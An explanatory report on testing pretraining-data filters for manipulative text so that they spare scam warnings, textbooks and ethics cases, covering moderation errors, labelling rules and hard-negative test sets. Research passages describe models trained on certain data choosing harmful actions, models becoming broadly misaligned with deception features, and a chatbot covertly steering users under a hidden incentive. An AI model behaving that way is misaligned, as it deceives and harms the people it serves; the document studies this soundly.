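# Testing manipulation filters on critical and educational writing

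## Why filters for manipulative text also catch warnings about it

Developers first train a language model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. Some of that text is manipulative, such as scams and texts that approvingly teach readers how to deceive and pressure people. To reduce it, a developer can use software to score every document for manipulation and delete those that score too high. Such a filter will also delete some protective writing, meaning critical or educational writing about manipulation, such as scam warnings, fraud-awareness courses, persuasion textbooks, journalism about deceptive web design and ethics case studies. A developer can measure how often this happens by running the filter on a test set of such texts. The same mistake happens on social media, where the public can see it. Nobody appears to have published a test set made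 for exactly this purpose, so much of the evidence comes from related problems, such as hate speech, scam detection and the filtering of dangerous knowledge.

### Two mistakes on Facebook

In October 2024 a police department in Taiwan reshared a Facebook post warning job seekers about fraudulent recruiters. The picture showed cartoon pigs and a bird in police uniform with a sign. Its Chinese text listed the usual marks of a job scam (high pay, no experience needed, easy money), and the caption gave advice and details of an anti-scam hotline. In July 2025 automated systems at Meta, Facebook's owner, flagged the post under the company's rules against human exploitation and removed it. The page's administrator appealed, and a human reviewer upheld the removal. According to the Oversight Board's *Taiwan Job Scam Warning*, the administrator then appealed to the Board, which can overrule Meta's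 moderation decisions. After the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists reviewed the post again and restored it. The Board formally overturned the removal on 29 January 2026 (date from Meta's case page, *Taiwan Job Scam Warning*, 2025).

Meta told the Board that the classifier made the mistake because the post contained the same signals as real scams. It added that its classifiers are trained to detect signs of a violation, and that posts that educate or condemn are rare. Meta's public policy, *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices*, forbids posts that offer jobs with a vague description and a promise of quick money, which is the kind of offer the police were warning about. The policy also expressly allows people to condemn fraud or educate others about it, so the post broke no rule, but the classifier failed to recognise this exception.

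A classifier that treats phrases such as "easy money" as a sign of fraud will often be right, which makes it hard to train it not to flag warnings that quote them. When the Oversight Board searched Taiwanese posts for such wording, it found that most of the matching posts came from individual accounts in job-search groups. Many looked coordinated, with identical text and images in several groups on the same day, and more than half told readers to make contact through WhatsApp, LINE or another messaging service.

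The human reviewer had less excuse for the mistake. Meta said the reviewer had missed important phrases in the caption, the hotline, and the fact that a police department had posted the warning. The Board thought that those cues, together with the warning emojis and the police imagery, should have made the decision easy. People will also have to label the documents in a test set, and a hurried labeller can make the same mistake as the machine.

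*Meta mayhem*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes a longer series of problems with the organisation's Facebook group, whose 42,000 members share news of current scams. In January 2025 staff saw a notice that the group was at risk of closure for breaking Facebook's rules. Ordinary support channels found nothing wrong, but the notice stayed up for almost three weeks, until Which? contacted Meta's press office. The warning reappeared in March and April. In October Meta suspended the group, which returned only after three days of urgent messages to the press office. The group's own rules may have contributed to the problem. Members must post scams as screenshots without live links, which is safer but means that a typical post reproduces the scam's wording. Meta said that both automated systems and human reviewers can misread fraud-prevention posts, and advised Which? to caption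 each one to say that it highlights a scam.

Two cases cannot give an error rate. The Taiwanese one also involved an older kind of classifier. Meta told the Board that no large language model took part in the decision. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that such models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. Meta says they make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. A current language model might well read the police post correctly, but wrongful removals continue. In October 2026 Meta's automated protections suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, although Meta says the trigger was a burst of automated reading and not the wording of a post.

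### Scoring a training corpus

Pretraining corpora are drawn from far more text than people could read. Common Crawl, a foundation that archives the public web, collected 2.14 billion pages in its August 2026 crawl alone, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) points out that filtered text from the archive goes into the most widely used language models. Developers therefore sort the text with software. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers used small classifiers to give each web document a quality score and one of 24 topic labels, which divided a pool of 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) into 480 bins. A manipulation filter would add another score to each document.

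*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024), a proposal on the web forum LessWrong, describes a way to filter deception and power-seeking out of training text. An existing language model scores each piece of text from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be undesirable. Pieces that score above a filter threshold are removed, and the model rewrites those that fall between a lower threshold and the filter threshold. Clarke says users could target manipulation in the same way, and estimates that reading all the text would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3. Clarke hopes that a model which never learns deceptive patterns will be harder to turn to deception later, but did not have time to train one on the filtered text, and concedes that such a model might become worse at detecting deception.

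Developers have already done this kind of filtering for dangerous knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at the AI company Anthropic to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored every document, removed those above a threshold and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. The paper suggests that developers could also filter out documents that encourage deception, scheming or sabotage.

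EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, on knowledge related to biological weapons, describes a filter that needs less computation. It sends a document to a classifier only if the document contains two or more terms from a list of about 6,000 specialist terms. The pipeline handled over 400 million documents with less than 1% extra computation. A word list would be a poor first step for detecting manipulation, though, because it would flag a scam warning as surely as a scam, and the classifier would have to tell them apart.

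It is not yet clear that removing manipulative text would make a model less manipulative. Manipulative behaviour can be measured. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments, with 10,101 participants, on how often a model used manipulative cues and whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. The evidence that training text causes such behaviour is weaker. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without text about AI systems. On questions that offered one acceptable and one harmful action, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI, without filtering, reduced the figure to 9%. Their blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and deliberately covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals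 of it. It did not separate critical writing from the rest, so the result cannot show whether keeping the critical writing would have made the filtering less effective.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied models that became broadly harmful after further training on subtly bad advice, and found that these models had stronger internal features for deception and manipulation. They traced the features that drove the harmful behaviour to web documents about villains and domination, but further training on those human-written documents did not reliably make a model misbehave. This weakens any argument that manipulative text is so harmful that a developer should accept heavy losses of good text to remove it. It does not refute the case for filtering, because brief further training differs from pretraining on a whole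 corpus.

In all these schemes, the scorer is the classifier or prompted language model that scores each document, and the developer removes documents that score at or above the threshold. Scorers can respond to surface features that have little to do with their target. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents in the style of Wikipedia and ran them through a widely used filter for educational quality. The reformatting changed the filter's decision on about 7% of them, letting in text that it would otherwise have excluded. This figure can't be used to estimate the error rate of a manipulation filter, but scam vocabulary may similarly cause such a filter to remove text it should keep.

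How much text a filter removes by mistake depends on its threshold. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939 after trying a range of values. A lower threshold removes more of the targeted text, but also more text that resembles it. The Oversight Board warned that lower confidence thresholds for Meta's classifiers could lead to the removal of posts that educate people about scams.

The Taiwanese police and Which? both noticed the moderation mistakes, complained, and eventually got their pages back. Authors can't do this when a developer drops a web page from a training corpus, because the page stays online and they never hear of its removal. Nor can they add a caption to satisfy the filter, as Meta advised Which? to do, if they don't know the filter exists. Outsiders can seldom check for mistakes either. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on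 language models and found that developers now tend to publish neither their filtering scripts nor the results. The remaining safeguard is to test the filter before training, because a model would need more training to learn from a page restored afterwards.

### Counting the errors

Testing a filter requires documents that people have already labelled as either endorsing manipulation or only mentioning it, and that distinction is not always clear. Suppose a tester runs the filter at some threshold on 1,000 labelled documents.

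| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative documents | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Documents that should be kept | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The filter removes 180 of the 200 manipulative documents, so its recall is 90%. It also removes 40 of the 800 documents that should be kept, which is a false-positive rate of 5%. Of the 220 documents it removes, 180 are manipulative, so its precision is about 82%. Precision depends on how common manipulative documents are, so a figure from a test set does not carry over to a corpus with a different proportion of them.

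A low overall false-positive rate can hide the loss of most protective writing. Suppose that a filter wrongly removes 5% of 800 documents worth keeping, and that only 10 of the 800 are protective writing. If the filter removes 8 of those 10, it has removed 80% of the protective writing. A filter that kept all 10 and made the same mistakes elsewhere would have an overall rate of 4%, only one percentage point lower. Stranisci and Hardmeier found a milder case of this when they applied existing filters to samples from Common Crawl. One list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men, a gap that a single total would have hidden.

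A random sample may contain fewer than ten such documents. If one document in a thousand were protective writing (again an invented figure), a random sample of 1,000 documents would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none. Enlarging the sample adds such documents slowly, and people have to label every document in it.

Researchers who study less common kinds of text routinely depart from random sampling for this reason. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) started from about 51 million passages in an open corpus and still had to balance its final samples by topic so that frequent subjects such as news did not swamp the others. *AuAu* (2026), a test of language models for authoritarian leanings, found few authoritarian responses in a pilot round of 40. For the next round of 200, the researchers picked more of the responses that a preliminary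 scorer had marked as authoritarian. In a related part of the work, they reweighted the results to match the true mix. That correction also matters for manipulation filters, because a tester who looks for protective writing among the highest-scoring documents will find plenty of it and will overstate how often the filter removes such writing in general.

A filter that does well on synthetic test documents may not do well on real ones. Chen and colleagues had no labelled data on weapons, so they had a language model answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions for the harmless half of a test set and questions about weapons for the harmful half. The best scorer on this set reached 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. But adding it to their main filter as a second step on the real corpus did not reduce the trained model's dangerous knowledge. They suspect that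 real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. To learn how a manipulation filter treats police warnings, a tester has to collect enough real ones to measure the error rate on them separately.

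## When a text about manipulation is itself manipulative

A filter that removes a police warning has made a mistake only if the warning was worth keeping, so someone has to decide which texts are worth keeping before the test begins. This is easy for a police warning but harder for a sales manual, or for a book that explains how to control people and is presented as help for victims of such control. Whoever labels the test set needs a definition of manipulation and a rule for separating documents that use or approve of it from documents that only discuss it. Philosophers have proposed definitions since the late 1970s without agreeing on one. Their disagreements hardly affect how an ordinary scam is labelled, but they do affect the labels of some of the texts that a filter is most likely to get wrong.

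### Where persuasion ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with an example in which Irving has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan. He can still exaggerate the advantages of the alternative, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her judgement or threaten to sulk. People commonly call such tactics manipulation and distinguish them from rational persuasion, which Irving has already tried, and from coercion, which would mean forcing her. It is much less clear what the tactics have in common.

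One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. A persuader gives people reasons to weigh, while a manipulator changes their behaviour in some other way. Subliminal advertising would be a pure case if it worked as people imagine. Read strictly, this definition excludes everything on Irving's list, because Tonya can still deliberate while he nags her. A looser reading, which counts any non-rational influence, covers too much. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may give the viewer no new information, yet they are not obviously manipulative, and neither is asking people to imagine how an action would feel to its victim. The looser reading would ruin a test set, because labellers would have to mark every vivid scam warning as manipulative.

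*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. On its account, you can influence people's decisions by changing their options or how they understand those options, and a persuader does either openly. In the paper's example, a car dealership manager who wants the sales team to work late can argue that long summer evenings bring in more commission, or can offer overtime pay. Threatening to sack anyone who refuses would be coercion, but the staff would still know why they were complying. A manipulator influences people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of, usually by exploiting some weakness in how they make decisions.

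An open guilt trip is therefore not manipulation in their view. They imagine friends who parade martinis in front of somebody who ought not to drink. The drinker knows what the friends are doing and can take it into account. But if other friends secretly arrange for the drinker to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, they have manipulated the drinker, even though the result is a better decision. Anne Barnhill and other philosophers still count a blatant guilt trip as manipulation, and ordinary usage seems to support them. People call nagging and peer pressure manipulative even though nobody fails to notice them.

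Barnhill is among the philosophers who treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes three "psychological levers" that a manipulator can adjust: belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, beliefs are true, desires are for things there is reason to want, and emotions suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make somebody fall short of these ideals. An appeal to fear can therefore be honest persuasion if the danger is real and the fear is in proportion to it. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, though Klenk rejects it. One weakness is that nagging and emotional blackmail can be manipulative without tricking anybody.

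Barnhill's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, adds that the manipulated person typically falls short of the ideals in ways that are against their own interest. Susser and colleagues point out that Barnhill also treats the ideals as objective, while for Noggle the ones that matter are those the manipulator believes in. This difference can change a label, as when a sincere believer in a worthless cancer cure writes a web page to frighten patients away from chemotherapy. The page is not manipulative by Noggle's 1996 standard, because the writer thinks the fear is justified, but it is by an objective standard. Labellers have a good practical reason to use the objective standard, because they can find out whether a treatment works much more easily than whether a stranger believes in it.

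Other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is needed, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. A persuader applies no such pressure, and a coercer applies more than anybody could reasonably resist. This definition covers nagging and emotional blackmail but misses quiet deception, and most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

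Some philosophers combine the two ideas and say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. Noggle has more recently argued that both work by inducing a mistake. A tricked person acquires a faulty belief or feeling, and a pressured person gives in against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen denies that any strict definition is possible and thinks that cases just resemble the clear examples of manipulation to varying degrees. Noggle and Cohen were still arguing about this in a 2026 special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics.

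Labellers can start work before the definition of manipulation is settled. Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying which feature of an influence people object to and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem. A labelling guide can list features such as false or exaggerated claims, a concealed purpose, emotions that the facts do not justify, and pressure that exploits a known weakness. Most scams have several of these. A fake bank email that threatens to close the reader's account makes a false claim, hides the sender's purpose and causes groundless fear, so it is manipulative under nearly every definition.

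All these definitions concern what one person does to another, but a labeller usually doesn't know how a document affected its readers. Susser and colleagues face the same problem, because strictly speaking nobody has been manipulated unless the attempt succeeded. They therefore focus on "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Labellers should likewise judge the tactic on the page, without guessing how many people it would fool.

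*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such guesses would be poor. In its experiment, 1,035 people discussed everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with a chatbot that in some conditions had a hidden incentive. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then ran four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the conversations, and the results did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Conversations differ from web pages, and a weak detector could also produce this result. Still, labeling documents in a training corpus by whether they changed minds would require evidence that nobody has for those documents.

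### Using, describing, teaching and endorsing

A document can also be about somebody else's manipulation. For example, a hotel might claim to have only two rooms left when forty are empty. At least four kinds of document might contain that claim.

| What the document does with the tactic | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it on the reader | The hotel's booking page makes the false claim | Manipulative |
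| Quotes or describes it | A newspaper reports that the hotel made the claim | Keep |
| Teaches it neutrally | A psychology course explains why the claim makes people book sooner | Keep |
| Endorses it | A guide for hotel managers recommends understating the number of free rooms | Manipulative |

One document can do several of these things. The guide for managers probably describes the tactic and explains why it works before recommending it, and it might also use a false deadline to sell its readers a training course.

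Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, a distinction that looks as if it could replace this table. In "Jim went to Paris", the writer uses the name to talk about a person. In "'Jim' has three letters", the writer mentions the name to talk about the word itself. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to people who argue against hate speech and misinformation online. Someone who writes that it is inaccurate to call a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" mentions the false claim to reject it. The researchers note that journalists, teachers, lawyers and people giving personal testimony also have to repeat harmful language. They found that even the best language model they tested often mistook mention for use.

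The distinction explains what went wrong with the Taiwanese police post. Fraudulent recruiters use the phrase "easy money" to attract applicants, and the police mentioned it to warn people. But the distinction can't determine the right label for every document.

The line between using words and mentioning them is hard to draw exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) explains that writers can mention a word without putting it in quotation marks, and that they can use and mention the same words at once. When a newspaper reports that an appeals court said the language of a law "makes no sense", it mentions the court's words and also uses them to state what the court thought. Advertisers can take advantage of this by, for example, quoting an unnamed analyst in a newsletter who calls some shares "the chance of a lifetime". The newsletter has only mentioned the phrase,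 but the quotation serves as a sales pitch.

A more serious problem is that people can mention a tactic with approval. Gligorić and colleagues took their examples of mention from people who were answering a hateful or false statement, so in their data mention and disapproval went together. Writing about manipulation includes a good deal of instruction, which often mentions a tactic with approval. Suppose a sales manual tells staff to say that another buyer is coming at four o'clock when there is no other buyer. The manual mentions the lie without telling it to anybody, because the sales staff who read it know the buyer doesn't exist, and the customers who will hear the lie never see the manual. A labeller who asked only about use and mention would put the manual in the same class as the police warning, but it belongs with the manipulative documents because it teaches a deception and approves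 of it.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a warning may itself be written to stir the reader's emotions. A bank that tells customers that criminals can empty an account within minutes wants to frighten them. Susser and colleagues discuss a close parallel, the graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers can easily work out that health officials put the pictures there to discourage them from smoking, partly by informing them and partly by frightening and disgusting them. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the pictures so that people would drink instead of smoke.

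European regulators make a similar distinction. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the practices prohibited by the EU's AI Act, including harmful manipulation by AI systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a system that appeals to emotions falls outside the prohibition if it remains transparent and gives accurate information. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) similarly summarises the guidelines' idea of lawful persuasion as an appeal to reason and emotions that also explains the system's aims and how it works. The prohibition covers AI systems that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it doesn't apply directly to web pages. But a labeller can still check a scam warning for accuracy and openness. The bank's warning passes if scammers really can empty accounts that fast and its only aim is to put customers on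 guard, while a page that exaggerates the danger to sell a monitoring service fails even if the company calls it a scam alert.

### Whether a labeller can know what the author meant

To decide whether a document endorses a tactic, a labeller seems to need to know what its author intended, and there is good reason to doubt that anyone can infer this from text. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* surveys social media platforms' rules and the software that detects hate speech and bullying. The rules often depend on the user's intent, but current software can't reliably infer it from short text, especially without context. One classifier, ToxicBERT, flags a joking threat to kill somebody over unwashed dishes as if it were real. People also find intent hard to judge. It may be even harder to judge in manipulation than in hate speech, because a manipulator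 often has a reason to disguise the purpose of a text.

The best reply is that the label applies to the document, so a labeller needs only the evidence of purpose in it. The same survey points out that lawyers usually work this way, treating a signature as an outward sign that somebody means to enter a contract rather than trying to look into the signer's mind. Writing about manipulation contains comparable signs. The author may praise or criticise the people who use a tactic. The word "you" may refer to the target or to the person applying the tactic. The advice may help a reader to recognise and refuse an approach, or to choose a target and overcome that person's objections. Labellers who disagree can point to the sentences that support their answers. A book chapter or long web page also contains far more of this evidence than a post of one or two sentences, where the objection is strongest.

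The EU's rules offer some support, since DLA Piper notes that they do not require a human intent to deceive. However, they depend on a system's effects, which a labeller can't observe. The precedent shows only that a workable standard need not require proof of intent.

Reading purpose from text can still fail in either direction. Some authors state no purpose. Instagram says it may allow hate speech shared to challenge it or raise awareness, but asks users to make that intent clear. A labelling rule with the same requirement would be too strict, because a textbook can explain how a tactic works without condemning it. Other authors state a false purpose, so a line that says "for educational purposes only" should count for little in front of two hundred pages of instructions for deceiving people. Some texts also contain too little evidence to judge, such as a bare list of ten phrases that make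 people say yes, which could be meant for salespeople or for their customers.

### Five difficult documents

The following examples are invented, but a large crawl of the web could easily contain documents like them.

A psychology textbook's chapter on scarcity explains that people value things more when supplies seem to be running out, describes some experiments and mentions, without criticism, that shops exploit the effect. A salesperson or a shopper could learn from the chapter, but it gives advice to neither, so a filter should keep it. Labellers should not count the possibility of misuse against it. Any description good enough to help people recognise a trick can also help somebody copy it, so the same reasoning would rule out every accurate warning.

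Suppose the author adds a section on raising sales. Advising shops to tell customers when stock really is low is recommending ordinary persuasion, because the claim is true and everybody can see why the shop makes it. But if the author recommends a countdown clock that restarts for each visitor, the shop would be lying to its customers, and the chapter endorses manipulation even if the other thirty pages are excellent. A developer who scores text piece by piece, as Clarke proposed, can label the sales section separately and keep the rest. A developer who removes whole documents needs a single label for the chapter. That label should be "manipulative" if the author devotes a whole section to the false clock, though labellers might reasonably hesitate over one careless sentence.

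A book on "dark psychology", a popular name for techniques of controlling other people, is marketed on its cover as protection against manipulators. Inside, it explains how to pick out a lonely person, how to win that person's trust quickly and what to say if the person becomes suspicious. Readers who want protection need to know how to recognize and end such an approach, while advice on calming a victim's suspicions is for the attacker. If most of the book is like this, it teaches manipulation with approval, despite its cover. A book with the same techniques and chapter titles would be protective writing if it told readers how to respond to each technique.

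A fraud agency reprints the complete script of a telephone scam in which the caller pretends to work for a bank's security department. The agency adds only a sentence introducing the script and another telling readers to hang up and call the number on their bank card. Criminals wrote nine-tenths of the text, but the agency quotes them to expose the scam, so a filter should keep the page.

The scam script also shows why labellers must see exactly the text that the filter will score. Suppose the developer's software cuts the page into pieces and scores the script without the agency's two sentences. That piece is simply a scam script, with nothing to show a model trained on it that the agency published it as a warning. The mistake would be the developer's, for separating the script from the sentences that explained it, and removing the piece would not be a false positive.

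A business school publishes an ethics case about a manager who must decide whether to keep a pre-ticked box that signs customers up for insurance unless they notice it. The case sets out the revenue at stake and the complaints, and ends with questions for discussion. A filter should keep the case, because asking students whether a practice is acceptable does not recommend it, though some labellers might mistake the lack of a verdict for approval. The filter should not keep the case if the only question were how the company could sign up more customers without their noticing.

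### A labelling rule

Labellers can reach these answers by asking four questions in order.

1. Which manipulative tactic appears in the document, and where? The labeller marks the passage and names the feature that makes the tactic manipulative, such as a false claim or a concealed purpose. If there is no such tactic, the filter should keep the document.
2. Does the document use the tactic on its own reader? If so, it is manipulative. An appeal to fear or another emotion counts only if the author misstates the facts, hides what the reader is supposed to do for the author's benefit, or puts pressure on a weakness.
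3. Does the document recommend the tactic, or coach readers with approval in applying it to other people? If so, it is manipulative. The labeller relies on the author's stance, the intended audience and what the advice would help a reader to do, and gives these more weight than a title or disclaimer.
4. Does the document only quote, describe, explain or criticise the tactic? If so, the filter should keep it, whether or not the author expressly condemns the tactic.

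People who know the subject, have read the whole text and understand the rule will still disagree about some documents. Those documents should carry a third label, "contested". The label is for disagreement among readers, so a document should not get it just because its author leaves a question open. It also should not be used for a labeller's hasty mistake, which a second look can correct, as it did for the Taiwanese police post.

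Readers may disagree about whether a tactic is manipulative. Patients seem more likely to agree to an operation if a surgeon says that 90% survive it than if the surgeon says that 10% die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which of these influences are manipulative, so it is debatable whether a filter should keep a handbook that advises surgeons to quote the survival rate. The filter should keep an ethics case about the same surgeon whichever side is right, because the case doesn't endorse the tactic.

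In other documents the tactic is plainly deceptive, but readers disagree about whether the author's purpose excuses it. Some security consultants send fake scam emails to a company's staff, with the company's permission, to find out who needs more training. A manual for these consultants teaches and endorses deception, but its aim is to protect the people deceived. A labeller who applied the third question strictly would call the manual manipulative, while one who gave more weight to its purpose would call it protective writing.

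A tester should keep contested documents in the test set but count them separately. Suppose labellers agree that 80 documents should be kept and cannot agree about another 20. The filter removes 4 of the 80 and 16 of the 20. Its false-positive rate is 5% without the contested documents, and 20% with them if all 20 should have been kept. A tester who published only the lower rate could make almost any filter look accurate by calling enough difficult documents contested, so the tester should report both rates and the number of contested documents.

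## Hard negatives and what earlier test sets found

The labelling rule determines each document's correct label, but a tester still has to choose which documents to label. Most web pages have nothing to do with manipulation, so almost any filter will keep them. A useful test set needs hard negatives, which are documents a filter should keep even though they closely resemble ones it should remove.

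A hard negative meets two conditions. Labellers who apply the rule agree that the filter should keep the document, and the document shares some feature with manipulative ones that a scorer could mistake for manipulation, such as their subject, vocabulary, tone or long passages of their text. A soup recipe meets only the first condition, and a sales manual that recommends lying to customers meets only the second. Neither condition depends on what a particular scorer does, so a police warning that quotes a fake job offer is still a hard negative when a good scorer keeps it.

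### Choosing, editing and mining

Testers can choose hard negatives by kind of writing. They might take every scam warning on the websites of twenty police forces, without first checking whether any filter removes them. The error rate is then easy to interpret, because it is the share of police warnings that the filter removes. But many of the documents will be easy for the filter, such as a notice that gives only a telephone number for reporting fraud and quotes no scam. Someone still has to find and label these documents. Testers may also overlook a kind of writing that the filter handles badly.

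Testers can also make hard negatives by editing. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed taking an item from an existing test set and changing it slightly, usually so that its correct label changes. Their definition starts from a document *x* and some measure of the distance between documents. The local decision boundary around *x* is the set of all documents within a small distance of *x*, together with their correct labels. A contrast set, written *C(x)*, is any sample from that set, and the people who build it usually pick documents whose correct label differs from that of *x*. A model has contrast consistency on *C(x)* if it labels every document in it correctly:

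ŷ(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

Here y′ is the correct label of document x′, and ŷ(x′) is the model's prediction. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for the distance between two texts, so the researchers let experts judge which changes are small.

For example, a bank might tell its customers, "If a caller asks you to move your money to a safe account, hang up." Replacing "hang up" with "do it at once" turns the warning into part of the scam. The edited text is a matched positive, a manipulative document with the same topic, vocabulary and register as a particular hard negative. Suppose a tester makes 100 such pairs and runs a scorer that reacts only to the words "safe account". The scorer labels both texts in each pair the same way, so its accuracy on the 200 texts is 50%. Its contrast consistency, the share of pairs in which it labels both texts correctly, is zero.

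Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing language tests and found that leading models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25% in some cases. One person could often produce 1,000 good examples in about a week. The researchers advise editors not to look at a model's answers while they work, because the edits would become biased towards that model's particular weaknesses. They also warn that a contrast set can expose a model's failures but can't prove that it has none, since nobody can write out every text close to the original.

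The quickest way to collect hard negatives is mining. A tester runs a scorer over a large collection of documents, has people label the ones it flags, and keeps those it flagged by mistake. The resulting set is as hard as possible for that scorer but may be easy for another.

Suppose scorers A and B each wrongly remove 100 of the same 1,000 scam warnings, a false-positive rate of 10%, but have only 20 of these mistakes in common. If the tester mines the collection with A, the test set consists of A's 100 mistakes, so A's false-positive rate on it is 100% and B's is 20%. Mining with B would reverse the figures. Neither result shows which scorer is better. The set mined with A also leaves out the 80 warnings that only B removes, so a developer who switched from A to B would not find those mistakes by testing on it.

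The same effect appears in a recent test of content moderation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModerationBench, a benchmark built from posts on the social media platform Bluesky. One part contains 1,000 posts that the platform's moderation service had not labelled but that closely resemble posts it had. The researchers judged that 34.6% of them broke the rules, which shows that the service misses some harmful posts. The service's recall on this part was zero because the researchers had picked only posts it had not flagged, so that figure can't be compared with the recall of other systems.

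Mined documents are useful for finding out why a scorer fails, but a tester who wants to estimate how often it fails would have to correct for how the documents were selected.

### Why a low false-positive rate can mislead

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), an early test set, combined the choice of particular kinds of text with minimal edits. The researchers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that when people quote someone to call them out, the moderation system picks up the quotation. The researchers then wrote 3,728 test cases, averaging about nine words, in 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hate speech, and the other 11 contain harmless text that resembles it, made by minimally changing hateful sentences.

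One of the tests of harmless text consists of 173 sentences that quote a hateful statement to denounce it. In December 2020 and January 2021, the researchers tried four systems on them. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model, which the researchers had trained on different collections of tweets. The other two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat.

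| System | Denouncements labelled correctly | False-positive rate on denouncements | Recall on all hateful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first version | 26.6% | 73.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT, second version | 32.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Perspective | 15.6% | 84.4% | 89.5% |
| SiftNinja | 79.8% | 20.2% | 9.0% |

A tester who compared only false-positive rates would have chosen SiftNinja, the least useful of the four systems. Its rate was by far the lowest, but it caught only 9% of the hateful sentences (last column). It had few false positives because it rarely flagged anything, and it still flagged denouncements more than twice as often as hate speech.

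The comparison with all hateful sentences is a little unfair to the other systems, because some of those sentences contain deliberate misspellings that make them harder to catch. Plain dehumanising statements are a better match, since many denouncements quote them. Perspective flagged 98.6% of those statements and 84.4% of the denouncements, so the condemnation made some difference, but not nearly enough. A test set therefore needs matched positives as well as hard negatives. Without them, a tester can't tell whether a filter keeps warnings because it recognises them as warnings or because it misses everything on that subject.

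These systems are now of historical interest. The test cases were unusually clear because the researchers left out humour and other content that people disagree about calling hateful. At least four out of five labellers agreed on nearly every case, but the systems still failed on them.

### Replies that repeat what they reject

Most of the HateCheck sentences came from templates. Gligorić and colleagues, cited earlier on the difference between using and mentioning harmful language, tested replies written by people. They used existing collections that pair a hateful or false statement with a reply arguing against it. Experts had written the replies to hate speech, while the replies to misinformation came partly from social media and partly from recruited writers. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

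GPT-4, the best model in the study, misclassified 8.89% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.21% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. It correctly flagged 80% of the hateful statements and 92% of the false ones, so it did not achieve these error rates by flagging almost nothing, as SiftNinja had.

The researchers also asked the models separately whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 misclassified mention as use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It flagged 15.78% of these misclassified replies as harmful, compared with 4.54% of the replies it correctly classified as mention. Confusion about mention could be causing the wrong flags, or obscure wording might make a reply hard to classify on both questions.

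Their prompt experiment is better evidence of a cause. The fullest version of the new prompt explained the distinction, told the model that mentioning hateful or false language does not make a text hateful or false, gave worked examples of both, and asked it to reason step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4's false-positive rate fell from 8.89% to 1.55% on hate speech and from 10.21% to 4.18% on misinformation, while recall fell by only about two and a half percentage points in each case. The step-by-step reasoning can't account for the whole improvement, because adding the explanation or the examples alone also reduced the errors.

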